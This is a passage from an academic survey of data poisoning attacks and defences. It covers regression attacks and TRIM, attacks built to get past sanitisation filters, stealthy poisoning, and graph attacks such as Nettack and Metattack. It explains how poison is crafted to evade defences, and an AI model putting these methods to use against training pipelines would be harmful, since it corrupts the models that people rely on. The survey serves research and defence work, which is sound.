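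Jagielski and colleagues single out optimising the responses as especially effective, but which change matters most is less clear than their paper suggests. For a LASSO trained on house prices with 20% poison, the baseline gave a mean squared error of 0.054, and starting from rounded responses raised this to 0.172. Also optimising the responses made no difference from that start, and gave 0.052 from the baseline's start. The error reached 0.369, almost seven times the baseline, only when the attacker both optimised the responses and changed the objective to the validation loss.

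A simpler attack, StatP, skips the optimisation. The attacker draws random points from a distribution with the training data's mean and covariance, rounds their inputs to the extremes, gets the model's prediction for each point and sets the response to whichever extreme gives the larger loss. StatP was usually weaker than the best optimised attack, but it did 11% more damage to a LASSO model that predicted loan interest rates. On the house data it took about a tenth of a second, compared with 337 to 408 seconds for the optimised attack.

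Jagielski and colleagues also expressed the errors as changes in the predicted dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. With 20% poison, a LASSO model's predicted dose changed by at least 93% for three quarters of patients and by at least 139% for half of them. With 8% poison, it changed by at least 75% for half of them. These are a model's predictions on a research data set, and a doctor would probably notice a dose that had more than doubled.

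### How TRIM works

Jagielski and colleagues' defence, TRIM, tries to find the clean points and fit the model at the same time. Suppose the training set has $n$ clean points and $p$ poisons, and the defender knows both numbers. TRIM does the following:

1. Pick $n$ of the $n+p$ points at random and fit the regression to them.
2. Compute the error of the fitted model on every point, including those left out.
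3. Keep the $n$ points with the smallest errors and fit the regression again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops changing.

If the clean data are 1, 2 and 3, the poison is 10, and the model is just an average, TRIM might start by fitting 2, 3 and 10, which gives 5. The poison then has the largest error, so TRIM drops it and refits to 1, 2 and 3, which gives 2.

No round can increase the loss, and there are finitely many subsets, so the procedure always stops. It may stop at a subset that isn't the best one. For the best subset, Jagielski and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds for any poison. Write $\alpha = p/n$. Then there are at least $(1-\alpha)n$ clean points on which the mean squared error of the fitted model is at most

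$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathcal{L}(D, w_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}(D, w_{\text{clean}})$ is the training loss that the learner would have reached on the clean data alone. The argument is short. The clean data is itself a subset of size $n$, so the best subset has a loss no higher than that of the clean data. At most $p$ of its points are poison, so at least $(1-\alpha)n$ are clean, and their total error cannot exceed the total for the subset. If the poison makes up a fifth of the whole training set, then $\alpha$ is 0.25 and the factor is 1.33.

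The guarantee leaves out the clean points that TRIM discards, and the model could be badly wrong on those.

In the experiments, the best attack multiplied the error of undefended ridge regression on the house data by 60. With TRIM, the error stayed within 1% of the unpoisoned model's in nearly every case, and in one case it was 6% lower. TRIM also ran in 0.02 seconds. Two standard methods from robust statistics, Huber regression (which gives large errors less weight) and RANSAC (which fits random samples and looks for points that disagree), did far worse. Huber regression tripled the error of the poisoned ridge model on the house data. But the attacker had optimised the poison against an undefended model, so the tests don't show how TRIM would perform against poison designed to get past it.

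### Treating the filter as a constraint

*Stronger data poisoning attacks break data sanitization defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2021) tests that kind of attacker against five filters. Two are the sphere and slab filters. The third removes points with a high loss under a model trained on all the data, the fourth points that don't fit the main directions of variation in the data, and the fifth points far from their five nearest neighbours. Each filter discards the most suspicious 5% of each class. The attacker may add 3% poison and doesn't know which filter the defender will use.

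The attacker's problem is the usual bilevel one, except that every poisoned point must lie in $F$ and the attacker maximises the loss on the test set. For the sphere and slab filters, the attacker works out $F$ from the clean data, assuming that 3% poison will hardly move the centroids. This shortcut fails with larger amounts of poison. With 30% poison on the digits 1 and 7, an attack by Steinhardt and colleagues that deliberately moved the centroids raised the error by 39 percentage points.

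An attacker can fool other filters more easily by clustering identical poisons, which gives each one near neighbours even when it is far from the rest of the data. Koh and colleagues prove that for a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression, and a filter that accepts a convex region for each class, an attacker who can produce a model with many different poisons can also produce it with copies of just two, one in each class. The attacker then optimises two points instead of over a hundred. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can prevent this by adding a little random noise to the copies.

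Koh and colleagues solve the problem in three ways. One is the influence attack, which follows the hypergradient, as Koh and Liang's attack did, but keeps each poisoned point inside $F$.

The KKT attack first picks the model it wants the learner to end up with, which Koh and colleagues call the decoy. To find a decoy, the attacker flips the labels of some test examples, adds them to the clean data and trains on the result. This tends to give a model that does badly on the test set but still fits the clean data fairly well, so a small amount of poison may be enough to produce it. Once the decoy is fixed, the inner problem reduces to the condition that the training gradient is zero there. Let $g$ be the gradient from the clean data and the regularisation at the decoy. For a support vector machine, the attacker looks for a positive poison $x_+$ and a negative poison $x_-$ that minimise

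$$\lVert\, g - \varepsilon_+ x_+ + \varepsilon_- x_- \rVert^2,$$

where $\varepsilon_+$ and $\varepsilon_-$ are the amounts of each and add up to $\varepsilon$. Both poisons must pass the filter and must lie within the margin or on the wrong side of it, since otherwise they would exert no pull. For fixed amounts this is a convex problem, so the attacker can solve it exactly and try several splits of the budget. Because the attacker knows roughly which model the learner will reach, it can also require the poisons to have a low loss under that model, which gets them past the third filter.

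The min–max attack is the 2017 attack with the same low-loss requirement added. Without this requirement, the attack picks points that the trained model fits badly, and the loss filter removes them, as in the three-number example. On the Enron email dataset, the unmodified attack reached an error of only 10% against this filter.

The table gives the results on Enron, where the clean error was 3%. The error listed for each attack is the one it achieved against whichever filter worked best. The third column shows the results when the attacker had to use the training data in place of the test set.

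| Attack | Test error, test set known | Test error, test set unknown | Time to reach 17% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 10.9% | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 16.5% | 27 seconds |
| Min–max | 23.7% | 19.0% | 28 minutes |

On the IMDB data set, adding 750 poisoned points, or 3% of the 25,000 training reviews, raised the error from 12% to 29%, compared with 23% for the 2017 attack. The influence attack was too slow to run on this data set.

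The influence attack, which followed the hypergradient most directly, was the slowest and weakest of the three, even though it was the only one to use a graphics processor. The other two still account for how the learner will respond, but they do so through easier convex problems. Koh and colleagues add that the influence attack sometimes gets stuck in poor local solutions, and the drop from 18.3% to 10.9% suggests that it was also tuned too closely to the particular test set.

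Word counts caused a separate difficulty because they must be whole numbers, and the optimiser produces fractions. Rounding each count up or down at random preserves its average but pushes the poison further from the centroid, so the sphere filter may remove it. For example, a count of 0.5 has a square of 0.25, but after rounding to 0 or 1 the average square is 0.5. Koh and colleagues built this extra distance into the constraint before optimising, which raised the error caused by the influence attack by a few percentage points.

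The attacks did much less damage on the two data sets that had earlier received good bounds. Koh and colleagues speculate that the text data may be more vulnerable because it has many dimensions and its classes are less cleanly separated. If the attacker planned for the hinge loss but the defender used a logistic loss, the loss filter prevented much of the damage. Stronger regularisation often helped the attacker, because it made it harder for the model to fit both the clean points and the poison. Demontis and colleagues had found the opposite, but with no filters and far fewer training examples.

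### Is the inner problem worth solving?

In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Vascon and colleagues (2021) go further and drop the learner from the attacker's calculation. They argue that linear classifiers are simple enough to poison without solving the bilevel problem.

Their attacker picks a class, finds where its examples are densest and puts a poison there with the label of another class. To estimate the density at a point $x_p$, the attacker uses a separate sample $V$ of examples from the class:

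$$P(x_p) = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{x \in V} \exp\left( -\frac{\lVert x_p - x \rVert^2}{h} \right),$$

where $h$ is the average distance between pairs of examples. The attacker climbs this function by gradient ascent. To save time, each poison is a weighted sum of a few randomly chosen examples, and the attacker adjusts only the weights. About 15 weights were enough for digit images with 784 pixels, and 30 for colour photographs with 3,072 values. The attacker never trains a model and doesn't need the victim's training data.

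This puts the poison in a very different place from the bilevel attack. In a two-dimensional illustration, the bilevel objective is highest in a far corner of the space, while the density is highest in the middle of the class. Both placements can work, because a distant poisoning point tilts the boundary by leverage, and many wrongly labelled points in the middle of a class make the classes impossible to separate with a line.

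Cinà and colleagues compared their heuristic with two hypergradient attacks, one against support vector machines and one against logistic regression. The tasks were two pairs of digits, with 400 training images each, and two pairs of photograph classes, with 300 each. The heuristic did about as much damage as the hypergradient attacks, and more when the victim used weak regularisation. It was also much faster, taking about 11 seconds to make 100 poisoned digits, while the hypergradient attacks took 2 to 8 minutes. The gap was widest for logistic regression on photographs, where the heuristic took 7 to 9 seconds and the hypergradient attack took 1.8 to 4.9 hours.

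Cinà and colleagues conclude that an attacker doesn't need to solve the bilevel problem exactly to poison a simple linear classifier. Their evidence is persuasive but limited, because neither of the attacks they compared their heuristic with solves the problem exactly. Both find only a local maximum, so the heuristic may have matched a weak solution rather than the best possible poison. They also left the KKT and min–max attacks, which had beaten a hypergradient attack on the Enron dataset, out of the comparison. The running times depend on one software library's implementation.

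The timed attacks also had large budgets. They poisoned 20% of the training set, compared with Koh and colleagues' 3%, and the exact position of each point may matter less with that much poison. The defender didn't filter the data, either. A poison in the middle of the wrong class is about as far from its own centroid as the other class is, and a slab filter measures that distance. Koh and colleagues tried a related attack that adds test examples with flipped labels, and found it much weaker than their own once the defender filtered the data. It's quite possible that the heuristic is enough against an undefended linear model, and that anticipating the learner becomes worthwhile when the budget is small or the defender is careful.

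### Trading damage for stealth

The most recent attack in this line returns to regression and to the bilevel problem. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, assume that the attacker knows the data and the model but not the defence. Since there is no known filter to use as a constraint, the attacker adds a general penalty for looking suspicious:

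$$\max_{D'} \; \alpha\, L(w^*; D_{\text{val}}) - (1-\alpha)\, R(D').$$

Here $L$ is the trained model's loss on validation data, and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the $\alpha$ in TRIM's guarantee. At $\alpha = 1$ the attacker cares only about damage, and smaller values put more weight on stealth.

The risk $R$ is the product of two losses on the poison, one measured against the clean regression line shifted up by $\sigma$, the clean model's typical error, and the other against the line shifted down by $\sigma$. For a single poison at a vertical distance $r$ from the clean line, this makes $R$ proportional to $(r^2 - \sigma^2)^2$. The risk is zero when the poison is exactly $\sigma$ from the line, and it rises steeply further out. The attacker therefore favours points that look like ordinary noise but all err in the same direction. The damage and the risk can differ greatly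 in scale, so Carnerero-Cano and colleagues divide each by a reference value to keep either from dominating. They compute the hypergradient by unrolling a limited number of training steps.

Poisons like these work because TRIM keeps the points that fit together best. If the poison in the three-number example is 3.5 instead of 10, the best-fitting three numbers are 2, 3 and 3.5. TRIM at its best solution then throws out the honest 1 and keeps the poison, which gives a fit of 2.83. Without a defence, the fit would have been 2.375, closer to the correct value of 2.

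Carnerero-Cano and colleagues saw the same thing on real data. They tested TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER (which looks for points with unusual gradients) on four data sets covering loans, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of appliances. When the attacker put most of the weight on stealth ($\alpha = 0.1$), most of the defences left the model with a higher error than no defence. Even against the attack that ignored stealth, some helped only when the poison made up less than about 15% of the data. The results for neural networks were similar.

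The more weight the attacker gave to stealth, the less damage the poison did to an undefended model. The paper reports each defence's effect as a percentage of the undefended error, so a defence that looks harmful against a very stealthy attack may be adding to an error that was small to begin with. The attacker also needs a lot of poison to make up for the weaker effect of each point. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to poison more than 20% of the data when it comes from sensors, because one vulnerability may affect thousands of identical devices. That is plausible for sensors, but much less so for data such as medical records.

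Their own defence, BayesClean, fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives a range of likely values for each prediction as well as a best guess. It rejects training points that fall too far outside that range. It doesn't need a trusted set of clean data and, unlike TRIM, doesn't require the defender to know how much poison there is. The width of the range depends on the noise in the training data, so it grows as poison makes the data less consistent. In an artificial example, TRIM began to miss poisoned points once they made up about 24% of the data, even though it was given their number, while BayesClean still removed them at 30%.

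On the real data sets, BayesClean was competitive with the other defences when there was little poison, and better than most of them above 20% to 30%. DUTI also did well, but it relies on a small trusted data set and did badly on the house prices. The attacker in these tests didn't know about BayesClean, just as the attacker in 2018 didn't know about TRIM. BayesClean's range also widens with the poison, which makes it easier for poisoned points to go undetected, and an attacker who knew about the defence could use the edge of that range in place of $\sigma$ in the risk term.

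## Poisoning the edges of a graph, 2018 to 2019

Most of the attacks so far treated training examples as separate items. In a graph the examples are linked, and an attacker can poison the links. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes fraudsters who fake connections to customers with good credit so that a credit-scoring system trusts them. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich published the first poisoning attacks on graph neural networks in 2018, and in 2019 they differentiated through such a network's training.

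### Classifying the nodes of a graph

In a citation network, each node is a paper, each edge is a citation, and a node's features record which words the paper contains. In node classification on such a network, the learner uses the known topics of a few papers to predict the topics of the rest.

Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the model that most of the attacks target. Write $G$ for the adjacency matrix, whose entry $G_{uv}$ is 1 if nodes $u$ and $v$ share an edge and 0 otherwise. Let $d_u$ be the number of $u$'s neighbours plus one, since each node also counts as its own neighbour. Each layer of a graph convolutional network (GCN) replaces a node's features with a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours' features, in which $v$ has the weight

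$$\hat G_{uv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}.$$

A node with three neighbours gives a weight of 0.35 to a neighbour that has no other links, but only 0.05 to a hub with 99 links. The whole network usually has two layers:

$$Z = \text{softmax}\bigl(\hat G \,\text{ReLU}(\hat G X W_1)\, W_2\bigr).$$

$X$ holds the features, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the trainable weights, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and softmax turns each node's scores into class probabilities. With two layers, a node's prediction depends on every node within two steps of it. Training minimises the loss on the labelled nodes only.

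On Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers on seven topics, Kipf and Welling trained their model with 20 labelled papers per topic and reached an accuracy of 81.5%. The same kind of neural network without the edges reached 55.1%. On Citeseer, another citation network, the figures were 70.3% and 46.5%. So the model gets much of its accuracy from the edges, and bad edges could greatly reduce that accuracy.

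### What changes when the data are a graph

A new edge between $u$ and $v$ mixes their features and increases $d_u$ and $d_v$, which reduces the weight of every other edge at those two nodes. The change can reach the prediction of any node within two steps, so an attacker can affect how the model classifies a node without changing that node's features or edges.

In this setting, called transductive learning, the learner has the whole graph during training, including the features and edges of the unlabelled test nodes, and only their labels are missing. Features of unlabelled nodes reach the labelled ones through the edges, so someone who controls only unlabelled accounts in a social network can still influence training.

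Evasion and poisoning are therefore harder to tell apart than they are for images. Jin and colleagues cover both with a single formula. In the notation used so far, it is

$$\max_{G' \in \Phi(G)} A(G', w^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_w \mathcal{L}(G^\circ, w),$$

where $G'$ is the altered graph. For evasion, $G^\circ$ is the clean graph, and for poisoning it is $G'$. In a transductive setting the learner normally trains on whatever graph it has to classify, which makes poisoning the more realistic case.

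An attacker who changes edges also cannot take the small steps that earlier attackers took, because an edge is either present or absent. Trying every combination of edge changes is infeasible. Cora-ML, a citation network similar to Cora, has 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges. Its nodes form about 3.9 million pairs, and the number of ways to choose 399 of them (5% of the number of edges) has more than 1,700 digits.

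### Nettack and the frozen surrogate

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) presents Nettack, a method that attacks one target node at a time. Nettack adds and deletes edges and can also change node features. The attacker changes the target itself in a direct attack, but may change only other nodes in an influencer attack.

They state the problem as bilevel, with the victim retrained on the altered graph, but they don't try to solve it in that form. They argue that gradients from the KKT conditions won't work with discrete data and so many parameters. The attacker instead trains a surrogate once, on the clean graph, and keeps its weights fixed. In terms of the formula above, the attacker solves the evasion problem and hopes the solution also works as a poison.

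The surrogate is a GCN without the ReLU. The two weight matrices then merge into one, and the class scores before the softmax are $\hat G^2 X W$. With $W$ fixed, $C = XW$ is a constant table with one row of class scores per node. For a target $v$ whose original class is $c_0$, the attacker maximises

$$\max_{c \ne c_0}\,[\hat G^2 C]_{vc} - [\hat G^2 C]_{vc_0}.$$

Once this number is positive, the surrogate misclassifies the target. The attacker can compute exactly how any flip (adding a missing edge or deleting an existing one) would change it. With $\tilde G$ for the adjacency matrix with ones on its diagonal, each entry of $\hat G^2$ is

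$$[\hat G^2]_{vu} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_v d_u}} \sum_k \frac{\tilde G_{vk}\,\tilde G_{ku}}{d_k}.$$

Flipping the edge between $m$ and $n$ changes only $d_m$, $d_n$ and the terms that involve those two nodes, so updating an entry takes only a few operations. At each step, the attacker makes the edge flip or feature change that does the most damage, until the budget runs out.

Exact scores avoid a weakness of gradients, which can misjudge the effect of adding an edge. Suppose an attacker wants to maximize $0.3g - 0.5g^2$, where $g$ is 0 if the edge is absent and 1 if it is present. The slope at $g = 0$ is 0.3, so an attacker following the gradient would add the edge, but adding it lowers the objective by 0.2. Zügner and colleagues compared gradients with the actual changes on their surrogate and found that some gradients had the wrong sign.

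They also had to decide what makes a change to a graph noticeable, since nobody can check a large graph by eye. Their main test uses the degree distribution, which records how many nodes have how many neighbours. In many real networks it roughly follows a power law, in which the share of nodes with $x$ neighbours is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. The test compares how well a single exponent fits both the original and altered graphs with how well a separate exponent for each graph does. The attacker may make a flip only if twice the difference in log-likelihood stays below 0.004. Two independent samples from the same power law would fail this test 95% of the time, but an altered graph can pass more easily because it shares nearly all its edges with the original.

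The attacker may add a word to a paper's features only if that word has often appeared alongside the paper's other words. Without this rule, the attacker added "david" to papers on neural networks, although none of them had contained the word.

In the experiments, the attacker could make two more changes than the target had neighbours. The targets were nodes that the surrogate had classified correctly on the clean graph. On Cora-ML, a retrained GCN classified 90% of them correctly before the attack and 1% after it. The attack also transferred to a column network, a different kind of graph neural network, where accuracy on the targets fell from 84% to 17%, and to DeepWalk, which doesn't use labels to learn its features, where it fell from 82% to 2%. Adding random edges to nodes of other classes left the GCN's accuracy at 61%. A gradient attack reduced it to 3% on Cora-ML, close to Nettack's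 result. On PolBlogs, a network of political blogs with two classes, the gradient attack left 41% of the targets correctly classified, compared with 6% for Nettack.

These results suggest that a frozen surrogate is enough for a direct attack, though the budget makes this easier. A target with three neighbours could have five changes, enough to overwhelm its neighbourhood, and retraining the victim model can hardly undo that. Influencer attacks were much weaker and left 67% of the Cora-ML targets correctly classified. They also needed to see about 75% of the graph to succeed, while a direct attacker could do significant damage after seeing only the 10% closest to the target. Researchers still test models against Nettack, as in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026).

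### Two levels into one for node embeddings

DeepWalk gives each node in a graph an embedding, which is a short list of numbers. Nodes that often appear close together on random walks through the graph get similar embeddings. A user can then train an ordinary classifier on the embeddings. To poison DeepWalk, an attacker would have to differentiate through the random sampling of walks, which isn't possible directly.

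Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, get around this with a known result. Under certain assumptions, DeepWalk does the same thing as factorising a matrix $M$ that can be computed from the graph. The best embedding with $K$ numbers per node keeps the $K$ largest singular values of $M$ and discards the others. Its loss is therefore

$$\sqrt{\sum_{p > K} \sigma_p^2},$$

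where $\sigma_p$ is the $p$-th largest singular value. The embedding no longer appears in this formula, so the attacker has a single-level problem, much as substituting $w^*$ into the objective did for the three-number learner. This works because the attacker is maximising the same loss that the learner minimises.

Recomputing the singular values for every possible flip would still take too long. Bojchevski and Günnemann estimate them from the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of the equation $Gu = \lambda D u$, where $D$ is now the diagonal matrix of node degrees and each $u$ is scaled so that $u^\top D u = 1$. To first order, a small change to the graph moves an eigenvalue by $u^\top(\Delta G - \lambda\,\Delta D)u$. A flip between nodes $i$ and $j$ changes two entries of $G$ and two of $D$, which leaves

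$$\Delta\lambda \approx \pm\bigl(2u_i u_j - \lambda(u_i^2 + u_j^2)\bigr),$$

with a plus sign for adding the edge and a minus sign for deleting it.

The estimate is poor in a tiny graph. In a chain of three nodes, it predicts that joining the two ends will move the eigenvalue 0 to $-1$, but the new eigenvalue is $-\tfrac12$. In a graph with thousands of nodes, one flip is a much smaller change, and Bojchevski and Günnemann found errors several orders of magnitude smaller than the eigenvalues themselves. Their full method makes further approximations, such as ignoring a logarithm in the definition of $M$. Even so, its estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with the actual loss over 20,000 random flips on Cora-ML, compared with 0.11 for a gradient-based version.

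The attack takes a few seconds. Adding 6% more edges to PolBlogs lowered classification performance by more than 23%. Deleting 500 edges from Citeseer, or 13.6% of the total, lowered it by 9.7% for DeepWalk and by 8.6% for a GCN, although the attacker had no labels and didn't aim at any particular task. Embedding loss is only a rough guide to this damage. Of the simple baselines, deleting edges between well-connected nodes raised the embedding loss most but didn't harm classification most.

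Bojchevski and Günnemann also attack single nodes by estimating how the eigenvectors change. They train a classifier on the clean embeddings and keep it fixed. A full treatment would have three levels, because the attacker would have to anticipate both the embedding and the classifier trained on it. They leave that for later work.

### Metattack

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, take on the inner problem itself. Their attack, now usually called Metattack, is indiscriminate. The attacker wants to lower the victim's accuracy on all the unlabelled nodes by changing edges. He knows the graph, the features and the labels of the labelled nodes, but not what model the victim uses. His problem is

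$$\max_{G' \in \Phi(G)} \mathcal{L}_U(G', W^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad W^* \in \arg\min_W \mathcal{L}_L(G', W),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_L$ is the loss on the labelled nodes and $\mathcal{L}_U$ the loss on the unlabelled ones.

The plus and minus signs in the paper are confusing. Its main formula minimises an attack loss defined as $-\mathcal{L}_U$, but its algorithm picks the edge with the highest gradient score for $\mathcal{L}_U$. Applying the algorithm's rule to the negative loss would select the edges that help the learner most. On their conference poster, Zügner and Günnemann write the problem as a maximisation, as above.

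The attacker can't compute $\mathcal{L}_U$ because he doesn't have the labels of the unlabelled nodes. He therefore trains the surrogate on the clean graph and uses its predictions as the missing labels. Zügner and Günnemann call this version Meta-Self. In another version, Meta-Train, the attacker maximises the loss on the labelled nodes instead, on the theory that a model that can't fit its training data will also do badly on other nodes. But because the attacker's objective is then the training loss, the hypergradient's indirect term is zero once training has converged. Anticipating how the learner will respond to the changed graph can therefore help in Meta-Train only because training stops before convergence.

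The surrogate is again $\text{softmax}(\hat G^2 X W)$, but this time the attacker retrains it after every flip. For a fixed graph, it is just logistic regression on features summed over two steps, so the inner problem is convex. It still has no unique solution in general. On Cora-ML, 281 labelled nodes have to determine about 20,000 weights. The attacker avoids the ambiguity by defining the trained model as the result of 100 steps of gradient descent with momentum, and gets the hypergradient by unrolling those steps. (Graph papers call it the meta-gradient, since researchers use the same method in meta-learning, where they tune the learning process itself.)

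The attack goes as follows:

1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph and guess the missing labels.
2. Start again from random weights and train for 100 steps on the current graph.
3. Compute the loss on the guessed labels and differentiate it through all 100 steps with respect to every entry of the adjacency matrix, as if the entries could take any value.
4. Score every pair of nodes, and flip the pair with the highest score that the constraints allow.
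5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Changing 5% of the edges of Cora-ML takes 399 rounds, each with its own training run. The score of a pair is

$$S(u,v) = (1 - 2G_{uv}) \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_U}{\partial G_{uv}}.$$

The factor in front is 1 if the edge is missing and $-1$ if it exists, because deleting an edge lowers its entry. The attacker may not leave any node without neighbours, and every flip must pass Nettack's test on the degree distribution. On Citeseer, dropping that test barely made the attack stronger.

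Here is one round on an invented graph of four nodes, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, with edges $a$–$c$, $b$–$c$ and $b$–$d$. For brevity, every flip is assumed to pass the degree test.

| Pair | Edge now? | Hypergradient | Score | Effect of a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$–$b$ | no | 0.3 | 0.3 | adds an edge |
| $a$–$c$ | yes | 0.5 | −0.5 | isolates $a$ |
| $a$–$d$ | no | −0.6 | −0.6 | adds an edge |
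| $b$–$c$ | yes | −0.2 | 0.2 | deletes an edge |
| $b$–$d$ | yes | −0.4 | 0.4 | isolates $d$ |
| $c$–$d$ | no | 0.1 | 0.1 | adds an edge |

Deleting $b$–$d$ has the highest score, but the attacker can't do it because $d$ has no other neighbour. He adds $a$–$b$ instead, then retrains the surrogate and recomputes all six scores, since the new edge may have changed them all. Each score estimates the effect of a very small change to an entry, but a flip changes the entry by 1, so Metattack's scores are approximate, whereas Nettack's are exact. Later work criticised these gradients, along with the defences and tests of the period.

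### The direct effect of an edge

In the three-number example, an attacker who ignored the poison's effect on training got a gradient of zero. On a graph, the same attacker gets a usable gradient, because the prediction depends on the edges directly, through $\hat G^2$, as well as through the trained weights. Zügner and Günnemann test a "first-order" attack that uses only the direct dependence and so takes less computation.

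However, the direct term can have the wrong sign. In a small example, one node has feature 1 and label 1, another has feature 2 and no label, and the attacker wants to raise the prediction for the unlabelled node. The model predicts $w(x + gx')$ for each node, where $x$ is the node's own feature, $x'$ is the other node's feature, and $g$ is 1 if the two share an edge and 0 if they don't. Without the edge, training gives $w = 1$ and the unlabelled node's prediction is 2. With $w$ held at 1, adding the edge would raise that prediction to 3. But the edge also raises $x + gx'$ for the labelled node from 1 to 3, so retraining gives $w = \tfrac13$ and the unlabelled node's prediction falls to 1.

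The derivatives at $g = 0$ show the same thing. The direct effect is $+1$. The weight changes at a rate of $-2$ and multiplies a sum of 2, so the indirect effect is $-4$ and the total is $-3$. The first-order attacker would therefore add an edge that does the opposite of what he wants.

### Results with 5% of the edges changed

Zügner and Günnemann tested the attack on Cora-ML, Citeseer and PolBlogs, with 10% of the nodes labelled. They ran it with five random choices of labelled nodes and trained each victim model ten times on every poisoned graph. The table shows how often a GCN misclassified the unlabelled nodes.

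| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 28.5% | 6.4% |
| DICE | 18.0% | 28.9% | 11.2% |
| First-order | 17.2% | 28.3% | 7.8% |
| Nettack on random targets | – | 31.9% | – |
| Meta-Train | 22.0% | 30.3% | 16.3% |
| Meta-Self | 24.5% | 34.6% | 22.5% |
| Metattack with true labels | 21.0% | 34.2% | 25.6% |

DICE is a baseline that deletes random edges within classes and adds random edges between them, using the true labels of all nodes. The first-order attack did little harm on Cora-ML and PolBlogs and none on Citeseer, which is good evidence that an attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy has to account for training in some way. Nettack wasn't designed to lower overall accuracy but still did well on Citeseer. It didn't finish within three days on the other two graphs.

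On Citeseer, the GCN did worse after the attack than a logistic regression that ignored the edges. Smaller budgets did much less damage. With 1% of the edges changed, Meta-Self raised the error to 17.0% on Cora-ML and 29.2% on Citeseer, both barely above the clean rates, and to 11.4% on PolBlogs.

Guessing the labels does not seem to weaken the attack much. With the true labels, the attack was stronger on PolBlogs, about the same on Citeseer and weaker on Cora-ML. An exact optimiser couldn't do worse with the true labels than with guesses, so the Cora-ML result suggests that the greedy search falls well short of the best attack. An experiment on Citeseer also suggests this. Zügner and Günnemann let the attacker change features as well as edges, with the same total number of changes (10%). The extra options should have helped or made no difference, but the error was slightly lower, at 37.2%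 instead of 38.6%. They attribute this to both kinds of change counting equally towards the limit, since an edge probably matters more than a feature. The gap is also within the margin of error.

Meta-Self transferred unevenly to other learners. It raised a column network's error from 17.3% to 20.3% on Cora-ML and from 28.3% to 32.2% on Citeseer. It raised DeepWalk's error on PolBlogs from 5.3% to 59.0%, worse than guessing between the two classes. It did not raise DeepWalk's error on Citeseer, although DICE raised it from 34.8% to 39.1%.

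### How much of training the attacker needs

Exact unrolling may not be necessary. Zügner and Günnemann also tried a heuristic that never differentiates through training. The attacker computes the direct gradient at every training step, holding the weights fixed each time, and adds up the results, whereas the first-order attack uses only the gradient at the last step. With the loss on the labelled nodes, the heuristic raised the GCN's error to 21.8% on Cora-ML and 31.9% on Citeseer. It matched Meta-Train on Cora-ML and was slightly better on Citeseer, but was weaker than Meta-Self on both. On PolBlogs it reached only 11.9%, but averaging it with the version that uses guessed labels raised the error to 19.8%.

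Zügner and Günnemann also cut the simulated training from 100 steps to 10. This strengthened Meta-Self on Cora-ML, raising the error from 24.5% to 29.7%. It weakened the attack on Citeseer and PolBlogs, where the errors were 29.9% and 17.4%, respectively. So the attacker gains a lot by accounting for training, but a longer or more exact simulation isn't always better.

### Clean graph, poisoned weights

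In another test, of where the damage ends up, Zügner and Günnemann trained one set of weights on the clean Cora-ML graph and another on a version with 25% of its edges changed, then tested each set on both graphs.

| | Weights from the clean graph | Weights from the poisoned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the clean graph | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy on the poisoned graph | 0.83 | 0.49 |

A model trained on the clean graph lost only two percentage points of accuracy when run on the poisoned graph, while a model trained on the poisoned graph did badly even on the clean one. Nearly all the harm therefore comes through training, which fits the failure of the first-order attack, which was based only on the edges' direct effect. A victim who discovers the poison has to retrain the model as well as restore the graph.

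On Cora-ML, 80.8% of the attack's changes were insertions, and most of those (71.4% of all changes) joined nodes of different classes. Another 15.3% deleted edges within a class. So about 87% of the changes were of the two kinds that DICE makes at random. DICE did far less damage, so it must matter which nodes the attacker picks. Zügner and Günnemann compared the inserted edges with the original ones by node degree, centrality and how far apart the two nodes had been. They found a preference for distant nodes with few neighbours, but it was too slight for a defender to identify the inserted edges.

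### Partial knowledge and cost

Because an attacker seldom sees a whole social network, Zügner and Günnemann tested one who saw only the labelled nodes and some of their neighbours, 30% of the nodes in all. They then copied the attacker's changes into the full graph. At 10% changes, the GCN's error rose from 16.6% to 21.2% on Cora-ML, but only from 28.5% to 28.7% on Citeseer, well within the margin of error. The Citeseer result doesn't support their claim that the attack increases errors consistently. The column network's error did rise on both graphs, and the heuristic did better than the full attack on Citeseer, raising the GCN's error to 30.9%. At the same nominal rate of change, an attacker who saw the whole graph raised the error to 34.5% on Cora-ML and 38.6% on Citeseer.

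The attack's main limitation is that it needs a gradient for every pair of nodes, whether or not they share an edge. Memory therefore grows with the square of the number of nodes, and the time for each flip grows with that square multiplied by the number of training steps. Unrolling also requires storing the weights from every step, which the heuristic avoids. Zügner and Günnemann put the limit at about 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card. The table of gradients for Pubmed, a citation network of 19,717 papers, takes up 1.6 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Using the heuristic with 30 training steps, they raised the GCN's error on Pubmed from 13.8% to 16.4%, compared with 15.3% for DICE. A network of a million nodes would need four terabytes for the table alone. They suggest that an attacker could avoid most of this by ruling out unpromising pairs in advance, but they didn't try it.

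## Stronger graph attacks and defences, 2019 to 2026

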